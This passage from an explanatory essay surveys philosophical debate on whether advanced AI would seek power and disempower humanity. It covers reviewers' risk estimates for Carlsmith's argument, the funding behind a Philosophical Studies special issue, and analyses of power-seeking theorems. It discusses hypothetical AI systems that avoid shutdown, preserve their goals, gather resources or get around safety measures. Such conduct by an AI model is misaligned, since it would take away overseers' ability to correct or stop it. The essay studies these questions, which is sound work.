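| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters (median, 2023) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

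Two more reviewers gave answers that do not fit the columns. Nate Soares of MIRI put the total above 77 per cent, and an anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001 per cent. Soares's figure is nearly four million times Thorstad's.

Thorstad and Carlsmith hardly differed on timelines, and Thorstad was more confident that APS systems would be feasible. Nearly all their disagreement was about alignment difficulty, where Carlsmith's estimate was 400 times higher, and disempowerment, where it was 80 times higher. If Thorstad adopted Carlsmith's estimates for those two premises, his overall estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. He had asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent.

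Wallace reached his low total differently. He gave only 10 per cent to the timelines premise, that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and suspected that nobody would learn to build such systems without also coming to understand their goals. He doubted that anyone would instil goals by means as crude as training data. That doubt now looks weaker, because developers have since relied heavily on training data and feedback to shape how their systems behave. If Wallace became certain of the timelines premise and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 2 to about 17 per cent, while Thorstad's would stay below one in a million after the same change. The totals alone therefore do not show how much progress in AI should worry each sceptic.

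Tarsney's figure for catastrophe is lower partly for an ethical reason. If AI systems took power from people, it might turn out that people should have given it to them. Levinstein, the only one of the four philosophers to give an estimate above Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily, and to the balance between aligned and misaligned systems. He also noted that humans are intelligent and not especially power-seeking. A foundation chose the four, so they are not a representative sample of the profession, but they do show that philosophers who had read the argument closely could disagree by a factor of more than half a million and explain why.

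In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel found the report clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but he was still unsure what permanent disempowerment would be like. He asked whether ordinary people would count as disempowered in the future Robin Hanson had described, where emulated human minds run the economy. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations are human and on how far people had chosen the outcome. He granted that a world in which people lost power through a series of voluntary trades was an edge case. Two reviewers who both give "disempowerment" a probability of 50 per cent may therefore have different events in mind.

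Garfinkel also objected to picturing an AI system as a single agent. Thousands of people and many separate programs built the International Space Station, and an automated engineering firm might likewise be a network of limited systems. In that case, institutions might be a better guide to its behaviour than human psychology, and keeping people at key points in the network might be a good safeguard. Carlsmith agreed that this could matter, writing that Google is an agent in some sense, but that predicting its behaviour as if it were a very large human would often go wrong.

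The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the early premises and much lower probabilities to the later ones. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith reported that he had moved only slightly towards their overall estimate of 1 per cent. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust a good record on short-term questions for a question about 2070. He also saw no special reason to defer to forecasters about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because that is largely a question of ethics. This last reply is fair but does not help him much, because the product of the superforecasters' medians would still be only half of 1 per cent if they had given catastrophe 95 per cent instead of 40.

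### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Several reviewers thought the method itself was biased. Yudkowsky had named the problem the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone breaks a prediction into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a small product whatever the truth is. If six premises each deserve 95 per cent, their product is 74 per cent, but a forecaster too cautious to go above 80 per cent on any of them will get at most 26 per cent.

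People may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. If misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would be evidence that alignment is harder, and governments slower to respond, than most people had thought. Anyone who ignores that evidence when estimating the probability of disempowerment will put it too low. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false, for instance if people built dangerous systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. Carlsmith accepted this point and thought it might add a percentage point or two.

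He also took the other worries seriously, but replied that an argument with few premises can hide steps that have to happen. As a check, he restated his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and the product was again about 5 per cent. He did not think this proved much, because he was used to the longer version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

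The reviewers' numbers give some evidence of the problem. Nine of the ten individual reviewers in the table gave totals equal or very close to the product of their separate figures, so any bias in the method will have affected their totals too. The exception was Kokotajlo, whose six figures multiply to 44 per cent but who gave a total of 65 per cent. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product because of the multiple-stage problem. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the total they gave. The same effect might explain this gap, although the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products.

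Soares and Lifland made the more basic objection that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring many things to go wrong, when one could equally treat survival as requiring many things to go right. If twenty organisations are able to deploy a dangerous system, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of never doing so, the chance that none of them does is only 36 per cent. Carlsmith's appendix includes versions of his argument that describe a good outcome, but these just reverse his original premises, so they do not test this objection. A better test would be to list separately what survival requires, estimate the probability of each step, and see whether the result agrees with his.

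### The argument's later use

Carlsmith's report became a common starting point, although it did not appear in a philosophy journal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes an appendix that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises one by one. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini draw on him repeatedly for what they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. Critics such as Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), have since argued against the claim that AI systems would seek power at all.

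Carlsmith also wrote a shorter version, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection on how much the far future should matter to decisions now. Thorstad, who had put the risk at about one in five million, was one of the book's three editors.

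## How the subject entered Philosophical Studies, 2023 to 2026

Levinstein, Tarsney and Thorstad, three of the four academic philosophers who reviewed Carlsmith's report, later wrote for the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*. At least eight of the other authors had spent part of 2023 on a fellowship that paid philosophers to work on AI safety. Four authors, including one of the eight, had worked at an Oxford institute that had recently taken up the subject. By then, language models had also made AI much harder for philosophers to ignore.

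### The fellowship

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which ran a philosophy fellowship in 2023. According to the Center's *About Us* page, the concepts of AI safety were still vague and ill-defined, and philosophers were the right people to clarify them. In *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) offered PhD students and postdoctoral researchers a $60,000 grant, plus student fees and help with housing, to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. The organisers explained in the discussion below the announcement that the work was full-time, so fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time.

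A dozen philosophers took part for seven months. Some already had university posts and specialised in quite different areas. Kirk-Giannini, for example, was an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, and Rutgers lists the philosophy of language and of religion among his interests. D'Alessandro (2023) gives his affiliation in *Is Deontological AI Safe?* as a centre for mathematical philosophy in Munich. Eight of the 13 guest speakers CAIS listed were professors of philosophy or ethics, including well-known philosophers such as Shelly Kagan, L. A. Paul and Lara Buchak.

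The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing the year, credits the fellows with 21 papers and with starting two books, the special issue and three workshops at leading philosophy conferences. Many of the papers were still drafts, and not all were about catastrophe. In one, Harding, D'Alessandro, Nicholas Laskowski and Robert Long argued that language models cannot replace people as research participants. In May and June 2023, Goldstein, D'Alessandro and Gallow released early versions of their articles for the special issue. Fellows posted *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a set of drafts, on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, to get comments from outside philosophy before a journal's referees saw the papers.

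The organisers had hoped to repeat the fellowship the following year if it went well, but the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page now lists it among past projects. The center scheduled a newer three-month fellowship in San Francisco for June to August 2026, on AI's effects on society and the policies that might help.

### Two Oxford institutes

The Global Priorities Institute, founded at Oxford in 2018, brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how people can do the most good. Its publications list has 13 items under philosophy on risks from AI, none dated before 2023. Its *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from about 2023, describes AI as "a new focus area" with three topics: catastrophic risk, how AI might change the long-term course of civilisation, and whether AI systems could themselves deserve moral consideration.

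Two features of the agenda made the subject easier for other philosophers to take up. GPI said it was as interested in careful arguments against the risks as in arguments for them. It also said that nobody had to accept longtermism, a controversial ethical view that gives great weight to the far future, in order to worry about AI. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough, since a catastrophe would harm people alive today.

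Both of Oxford's institutes closed during the period: FHI, which Bostrom had founded in 2005, on 16 April 2024, and GPI at the end of July 2025. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, FHI complained of "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later decided not to renew its staff's contracts. The faculty did not publish its reasons, according to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, so FHI's closure is poor evidence of what Oxford's philosophers thought about research on AI risk.

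### Language models

CAIS announced its fellowship before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so excitement about chatbots did not create it. But the new systems gave philosophers with no connection to CAIS or Oxford a reason to be interested in the subject. Tarsney's article in the special issue starts from the claim that language models now have human-level linguistic abilities in many contexts, according to its abstract on PhilArchive. He worries that people could use them to deceive others on an unprecedented scale, and argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards of honesty than people usually have to meet.

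Philosophers could also test their ideas on the new systems, whereas the systems discussed in the previous decade's literature were nearly all imaginary. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried two methods for detecting whether a language model "believes" what it says, and found that both failed in simple cases.

The public debate grew at the same time. In May 2023 CAIS published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed it, and newspapers around the world reported it. The fellowship, GPI's new agenda and the public alarm all came within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say how many of the papers each one prompted.

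### The special issue

Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited the *Philosophical Studies* issue. CAIS advertised it in June 2023 with a submission deadline of 1 November, and by the end of the year the editors had received more than 30 papers. The journal published articles online as they were ready. Bales's came out in 2023, and Thornley's and Thorstad's in 2024. All the articles appeared together in volume 182, number 7, in 2025.

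If "more than 30" means fewer than 40, and if nearly all the published papers came from that group, the editors accepted more than half, a much larger share than leading general journals usually take. Standards may still have been high, because people who answer a specific call may send better papers than average. But the high acceptance rate makes the issue's 22 papers weaker evidence of the profession's interest than 22 separate acceptances would have been.

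The catalogue of the Digitale Bibliotheek gives the titles and the first author of each article. They can be sorted like this:

| Subject | Articles | First authors |
|---|---|---|
| Premises of the catastrophe argument | 7 | Bales, Boudry, Gallow, Kasirzadeh, Sharadin, Thorstad, Tubert |
| Control and shutdown | 4 | Cappelen, Goldstein, Neth, Thornley |
| Whose values to align with, or which | 4 | D'Alessandro, Gabriel, Lloyd, Zhi-Xuan |
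| Present-day systems | 4 | Levinstein, Millière, Rudolph, Tarsney |
| Welfare of AI systems | 2 | Hong, Long |
| What AI safety is | 1 | Harding |

A few articles could go in another row. D'Alessandro asks whether an AI would be safe if it followed moral rules instead of trying to bring about the best outcome. That question is as much about control as about values. Tarsney discusses future systems as well as current ones. But however the articles are reasonably sorted, about half the issue is about whether advanced AI would be dangerous and how people could keep control of it.

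In the first row, Gallow, Bales and Sharadin examine whether AI systems would seek power or maximise expected utility, Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden catastrophes from gradual ones. Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen point out that a machine that can revise its goals, as Müller and Cannon imagined, could give up a safe goal as well as a dangerous one. People sometimes make choices that change their deepest values. If humanlike intelligence includes that ability, nobody can guarantee that a humanlike AI will keep the values its designers gave it.

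The two articles on welfare consider the interests of AI systems, which the older literature mostly left aside. Long and his co-authors ask whether safety measures such as confinement might wrong AI systems whose interests matter morally. Frank Hong imagines AI systems that get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Many theories about the value of welfare seem to imply that people should hand everything over to such systems. Hong proposes a theory that gives weight to how well groups do, which would justify preserving humanity. The problem he raises bears directly on Carlsmith's last premise, that humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe.

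CAIS named ten of the fellows in its news about the fellowship. Eight of them wrote for the issue: D'Alessandro, Gallow, Goldstein, Harding, Kirk-Giannini, Long, Sharadin and Thornley. They wrote or co-wrote at least seven of the 22 articles. Among the contributors, Bales, Tarsney, Thornley and Thorstad had been on GPI's staff. Counting Thornley's article once, people connected to the fellowship or to GPI contributed to at least ten articles. The number could be higher, because CAIS's news does not list every fellow and the catalogue omits co-authors.

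### What counts as AI safety

Harding wrote the opening article, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), with Kirk-Giannini, one of the issue's editors. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, the view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include algorithmic bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation as well as human extinction. The definition excludes research on how AI could help people flourish, for instance, because that research is not about harm.

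Many researchers would accept this definition if asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, however, that in practice the field often uses a narrower one, on which AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause. They call this the Catastrophic Conception. Their examples include MIRI's account of its own research and a 2021 paper whose first author was Hendrycks, the issue's other editor. They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because it would exclude work done without engineering methods, such as arguments about the orthogonality thesis. That view would also exclude most of the special issue, so philosophers have an interest in rejecting it.

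In the article, Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, the study of what a term should mean rather than what people already mean by it. They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's central projects belong together and that would help to reduce harm when people use it.

On the first job, they point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text engineers trained them on. It would be arbitrary to count research on only one of these as AI safety. Much of the field's technical work is similarly useful whatever the size of the harm. For example, people who study how to make a model ignore malicious inputs usually work on existing systems, and their results apply to small and large harms alike.

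On the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two research communities. One ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and the other automatically favours projects about future catastrophes. They conclude that the first would prevent more harm, because the second will sometimes pass over a better project. This is close to true by definition, since a community that could rank projects correctly would gain nothing from any restriction. But real communities make mistakes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist. A field that rewarded whatever it could easily assess might therefore neglect future dangers even if they were more serious. That is a reason to reserve some specialists, and perhaps some money, for catastrophe within the broad field they recommend.

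Under the Safety Conception, preventing catastrophe is part of AI safety but has no automatic priority over other work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that it will not do more good than other ways of reducing harm. They give little argument for this, and it does not follow from their definition. Someone as worried as Kokotajlo could accept the Safety Conception and still want nearly all the field's effort to go into preventing catastrophe, while someone as doubtful as Thorstad would want much less. The definition determines who belongs to the field, but how the field should divide its time still depends on the probability of catastrophe, about which Carlsmith's reviewers had disagreed.

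Their practical proposals are easier to accept. They think that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that researchers on both kinds of harm should share conferences and publication venues, and that funders should support good work even if it never mentions catastrophe. The special issue is already consistent with some of this advice, since it includes Rachel Rudolph's article on bias in machine learning alongside the papers on shutdown and superintelligence.

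### Later work in the journal

*Philosophical Studies* also continued to publish papers on the subject outside the special issue. Pattison (2025) describes two of them in *July Edition*, an instalment of a newsletter on the philosophy of computing. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler question whether rational agents have to preserve their goals, as the instrumental convergence thesis implies. Jakob Stenseke asks whether people should talk openly about how to control artificial general intelligence. His two reasons for doubt are that discussing a safety measure might help a misaligned system get around it, and that a system that learned how much people feared it might come to see them as a threat. He recommends more care about what people say and where, but not silence. Even that care has a drawback, because researchers find mistakes in safety measures by discussing them, and leaving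 a flawed measure uncriticised could be worse than letting a system learn about a good one.

In 2025 the journal was also inviting papers for an issue on superintelligent robots. Gordon (2025), who was editing the issue with David Gunkel, extended the deadline to 31 October in *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*. They asked for work from any philosophical perspective on machines that might exceed human intelligence, in ethics, metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of mind. Pattison's list of topics includes alignment and risks to society, so the argument for catastrophe falls within the call but is not its main subject. The AI safety issue was completed more than a year after its deadline, and at the same pace the robots issue would be completed in about 2027.

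### Whether funders shaped the subject

Some of the growth came from deliberate spending. CAIS said openly that it wanted to promote and incentivise AI safety research among academic philosophers. The money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind Carlsmith's report. It recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to CAIS for the fellowship, a workshop on making AI systems robust against attack, and competition prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the award to February 2023. Hendrycks then co-edited an issue in which at least eight authors, including his co-editor, had been fellows of his own organisation.

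The funders supported several critics of the argument for catastrophe. Gallow and Sharadin were fellows, Bales and Thorstad had worked at GPI, and all four criticise a premise of that argument or a common defence of one. They wrote four of the seven articles in the first row of the table. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein entered an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy while they were fellows, and in August 2023 published an article arguing that a new kind of AI system, built around a language model, reduces the risk of existential catastrophe. Hendrycks also co-edited an issue that includes a criticism of his own argument that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people choose which systems to keep and copy, as breeders do with dogs, and may well select for obedience.

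A funder can influence which questions philosophers ask without influencing their answers. Thorstad's article argues against the singularity hypothesis, but it still gives the hypothesis 25 pages in a leading journal and gives other philosophers a reason to reply. The fellowship's seven months of full-time pay is a strong reason to change subject, especially for a PhD student. People who thought the topic a waste of time were unlikely to apply, so the critics among the fellows probably already found the argument worth discussing. The fellowship is therefore better evidence of how well the argument stands up to careful readers than of how many philosophers would have chosen to read it without the funding.

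Work that continued after the funding ended would be stronger evidence of interest in the subject. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records that Open Philanthropy gave CAIS an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 that month, enough for about a year's running costs. The fellowship had finished by then, and both Oxford institutes later closed. The papers by Southan and colleagues and by Stenseke, and the call for the robots issue, suggest that interest has continued since. But philosophy articles often take a year or two from first draft to print, so much of what journals published up to 2026 may have been started while the funding was still available.

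## The dispute over whether AI systems would seek power, 2023 to 2026

Carlsmith's argument only works if AI systems would seek power at people's expense, and from 2023 philosophers examined that step closely. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, reduced the case for existential risk to what they called the "Ur-argument". Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence. People can build AI systems that are smarter than humans and have goals.
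2. Capability. Such systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals.
3. Power-seeking. There are natural pressures for them to pursue power at the expense of humans, unless they have specific safeguards or their goals happen to fit human well-being.
4. Non-alignment. By default, they will have neither.
5. Incentive. People will want to build them despite the risks.
6. Superiority. Once they exist, it will be extraordinarily difficult to stop them from gaining power and harming humanity.
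7. So humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe.

Defenders of the power-seeking premise often run together three claims, which Thorstad separates in his 2026 paper under longer names:

- Usefulness. Power would help an agent achieve most goals it might have.
- Pursuit. Capable agents would therefore be likely to seek power.
- Catastrophic pursuit. They would be likely to seek so much that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

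Bostrom's 2012 thesis states the claim about usefulness and infers the claim about pursuit from it, but an argument for catastrophe must also show that the pursuit would be catastrophic. Thorstad's own case shows how much these claims differ. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world. Thorstad's case is weaker evidence about AI systems, which might not have the values that restrain him.

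"Power" is ambiguous too. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish resource control from what they call goal-robust power. Resource control is command over things that matter to humanity. An agent has goal-robust power when it is well placed to achieve its own goal whatever happens. A traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down has more goal-robust power than one who can't. Levinstein and Rushing also describe goal-agnostic power, which is a position that looks useful to an observer who does not know what the agent wants.

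Levinstein and Rushing argue that any capable planner with a distant goal would seek goal-robust power. But the main danger to people comes from control of resources, and a planner might not need much of it. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States. A machine built to calculate digits of pi might seize the world's chip factories, or it might decide that it was better off with a healthy economy that kept making and improving chips. The danger would be much greater if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or needed large quantities of a material that they also needed. Levinstein and Rushing call their position "power-seeking agnosticism", and they personally estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

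### Whether AI systems would have goals

The Ur-argument begins with systems that have goals. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) asks why AI systems would have any, since existing machines perform many tasks without wanting anything, except in a loose and metaphorical sense. He thinks the worry is fair but sets it aside. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini report Carlsmith's answer that systems with goals are very useful for complex tasks, so designers will build them deliberately or training will produce them unintentionally. They also report that the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people could and should build advanced AI without goals in this sense.

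Companies have strong reasons to build systems that pursue goals, though Drexler may be right about what is possible. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that a language model is not much of an agent by itself. But a developer can put one inside a larger program that takes an objective from a user, has the model write a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Such "language agents" can replace human labour, which makes them potentially very valuable.

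An agent can have goals without maximising expected utility. The coherence argument is supposed to connect the two. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, it will pay to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the original apple. It then has the fruit it started with and three pence less. Results in decision theory suggest that agents who do not maximise expected utility are open to sure losses of this kind. Yudkowsky and others inferred that an advanced AI would maximise expected utility, because training would remove any tendency to take such losses.

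In "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?", published in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*, Adam Bales stated this argument more carefully than its supporters had and concluded that it fails. One problem is that training can only be expected to protect a system from losses it is likely to meet. If nobody offers the three swaps, the circular preferences cause no loss. An agent might also foresee the pattern and refuse the last trade, avoiding the loss even though its preferences would still be circular.

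The conclusion would prove little anyway because, as Levinstein and Rushing point out, nearly any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function. A machine that sits still, for example, maximises a function that gives the highest value to sitting still. To predict that a system would gather power, we need to know that it cares about outcomes in the wider world, which the coherence argument does not establish. Tarsney is also sceptical of the argument, but he assumes expected utility maximisation in his own work because it is the standard model of an instrumentally rational agent.

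Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents lower the risk of catastrophe because they are easier to align. These agents store their goals and plans as readable text and understand ordinary instructions, so designers do not have to translate what they want into a numerical reward. However, people can learn the system's goals from the text only if it guides what the underlying model does.

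### Goals drawn at random

Suppose a system does have goals, but nobody knows what they are. It can stop, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose later among three others. Someone completely ignorant of its goals might treat the values it puts on the four outcomes as independent random draws from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the one it values most, so a rational system will continue with a probability of 75 per cent. If continuing left 99 outcomes open, the probability would be 99 per cent.

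The example supports the claim that options are useful, but only because continuing carries no penalty. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and continuing subtracts 0.25 from the value the system gets. The probability that it continues then falls to almost exactly one half. The three further outcomes are as useful as before, but in many cases they are not good enough to make up for the penalty.

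The result also fails if designers shape the system's goals. Suppose they train it to value stopping above everything else, and the training works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the values random. The system then continues in only 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5 per cent, of cases. If continuing could lead to 99 outcomes, the figure is still just under 10 per cent. The number of options hardly matters because the figure depends almost entirely on how reliable the training is. Still, 7.5 per cent could be far too high for a system capable of great harm.

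Gallow works out what follows from random goals in general. He represents the desires of an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, with a function that assigns a number to each possible world. To express total ignorance of her desires, he assumes that every world has the same expected value for her, that she is as likely to value a world a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and that learning how much she values one world reveals nothing about how much she values another. He then asks which acts Sia would be likely to choose.

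In a single choice between two acts with no later decisions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, however different they are. With three or more acts, she is more likely to prefer one that leaves less to chance, at least if her values follow a bell curve. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability it gives to each possible world, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act that is certain to produce one world scores 1, and an act with an even chance of two worlds scores about 0.71. The value of a gamble is an average, and averages are rarely extreme, so an act with a certain result is more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst.

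The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that each of three acts has a probability of at least 25 per cent, so none can have more than 50. No one can therefore make a strong prediction about what she will do in a choice like this without knowing something about her desires.

Decisions made in stages produce two other biases. Sia will tend to preserve her desires, as Bostrom thought, and to favor acts that give her more choices later, as in the example of stopping and continuing. But Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. Improving her own mind might leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. And if her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting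 resources first would delay the delivery.

Having more choices later is not the same as having more power, though the two can overlap. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to deal with. That is possible, but it is hardly a safeguard, because the agent might have little use for those options or might think people would probably take away many more.

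Gallow concludes that the biases he found give Bostrom's view at best weak support. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini point out that Gallow's argument, like those of Bostrom's supporters, relies on randomly chosen desires. If the goals of real systems usually have something in common, such as requiring a lot of computing power, those systems might seek resources even though agents with random desires would not. Gallow thinks the dangers are hard to identify by reasoning alone and calls for more careful empirical work.

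### Promoting a goal and keeping it

Even the claim that power is useful needs more explanation than it usually gets. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin reads Bostrom as arguing that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals. Sharadin accepts the second claim but asks what "promotes" means.

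Promoting a goal is naturally understood as making success more probable, but that requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing is an obvious baseline, but it gives the wrong result in a case Sharadin imagines. Artie, a job applicant, is sure to get the job if he does nothing and sure to lose it if he does anything else. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more probable than doing nothing does.

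Comparing an action with not doing it also fails. Suppose Artie would get the job by emailing either the head of department or the dean, and would email the dean if not the head. Emailing the head then guarantees the job but does not raise the probability of getting it, because Artie would have got it anyway.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Writing to the head promotes Artie's getting the job compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean. On this view, the claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete without a stated alternative. Acquiring them may promote most goals compared with doing nothing, but not compared with acquiring a modest amount. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor a rival one, based on how well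 an action fits a goal, supports Bostrom's conclusion.

Someone who agrees with Bostrom can supply the missing comparison by claiming that, for most goals, acquiring extreme resources is better than every alternative. This would be alarming if true, but the usefulness of energy and money does not establish it. Sharadin's argument is therefore compatible with the ordinary claim that resources are useful, but it undermines most of what people wanted to infer from that claim. He also suspects that any reasons agents have to acquire extreme resources are usually very weak.

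Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute the idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals, the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had confirmed. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have. Suppose a student who wants to be a doctor studies hard on Monday and loses the ambition on Tuesday. By Wednesday she has stopped studying, but she no longer has a goal that requires it, so she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure of instrumental rationality.

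This is persuasive when a goal simply fades, but less so when the agent causes the change. If the student still wants to be a doctor on Monday and takes a pill that will destroy that ambition, she makes her present goal harder to achieve, which an ordinary decision theorist would call a mistake. Bostrom's paperclip maker faces the same kind of choice when its designers offer to rewrite its goals.

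Southan posted about the paper on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, and quoted the further reply that people are likely to build AI systems that judge all future states by the values they have now, partly because humans roughly do the same. Such a system would have a reason to protect its present values whether or not rationality requires every agent to do so. The timing problem may therefore refute a claim about what rationality requires without refuting the prediction about many real systems.

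Southan announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that the paper came out of a reading group led by Bales, in a project involving the Global Priorities Institute. The paper is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that interest in the subject had spread beyond the funded programmes.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers tried to replace informal reasoning about power with mathematics. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider a system that moves among a finite number of states, earns a reward in each one, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

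Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V* is the most total reward the system could earn starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E averages over the reward functions the system might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only the reward the system can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So a state has a lot of power if a system starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

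Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer. They also prove that, under certain conditions, moving toward the larger set of options is the best policy for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. In the example of stopping and continuing, four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best outcome can be reached only by continuing.

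The theorems apply to shutdown because a system that is switched off stays in one state for ever, so most ways of shuffling rewards among states favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that the best policies for far-sighted systems tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

A 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI concerns an agent that divides its resources among regions of the universe. The agent will strip a region of resources if it is indifferent to that region and can use them better elsewhere, or if it cares about the region a little and the gain elsewhere is large enough. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds this true but unsurprising, and compares it to his grinding coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him. The theorem does not imply that the agent would care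 little about the region where people live. Designers might give that region the highest weight, in which case the agent would strip other regions to benefit people.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

In two overlapping papers, a 2024 working paper and one from June 2026, Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish catastrophic pursuit. He says Turner's system seeks power only in the sense of being better placed to achieve its goals, and a system with the goal of benefiting humanity or saving the whales would seek power in the same sense. Avoiding shutdown would amount to disempowering humanity only if the system had to disempower humanity to stay on. Thorstad thinks it is more natural to use the shutdown result later in the argument, to explain why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying to take over.

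He also describes a simple way to reverse Turner's result, which is to replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the system can move around in but never leave. In each state, the system might count a different sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the system's environment, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example above, if stopping led to ten harmless outcomes and continuing led to three, the system would stop ten times in thirteen.

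Turner's defenders could accept this, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. The defenders could instead say that a sophisticated system would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another. This is the more sensible reply, but it means that what a system will do depends on which differences it cares about, not just on the number of states. Defenders might add that the outside world contains far more differences that useful systems would care about than any Dreamland does. This seems plausible, but it is an assumption about goals, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

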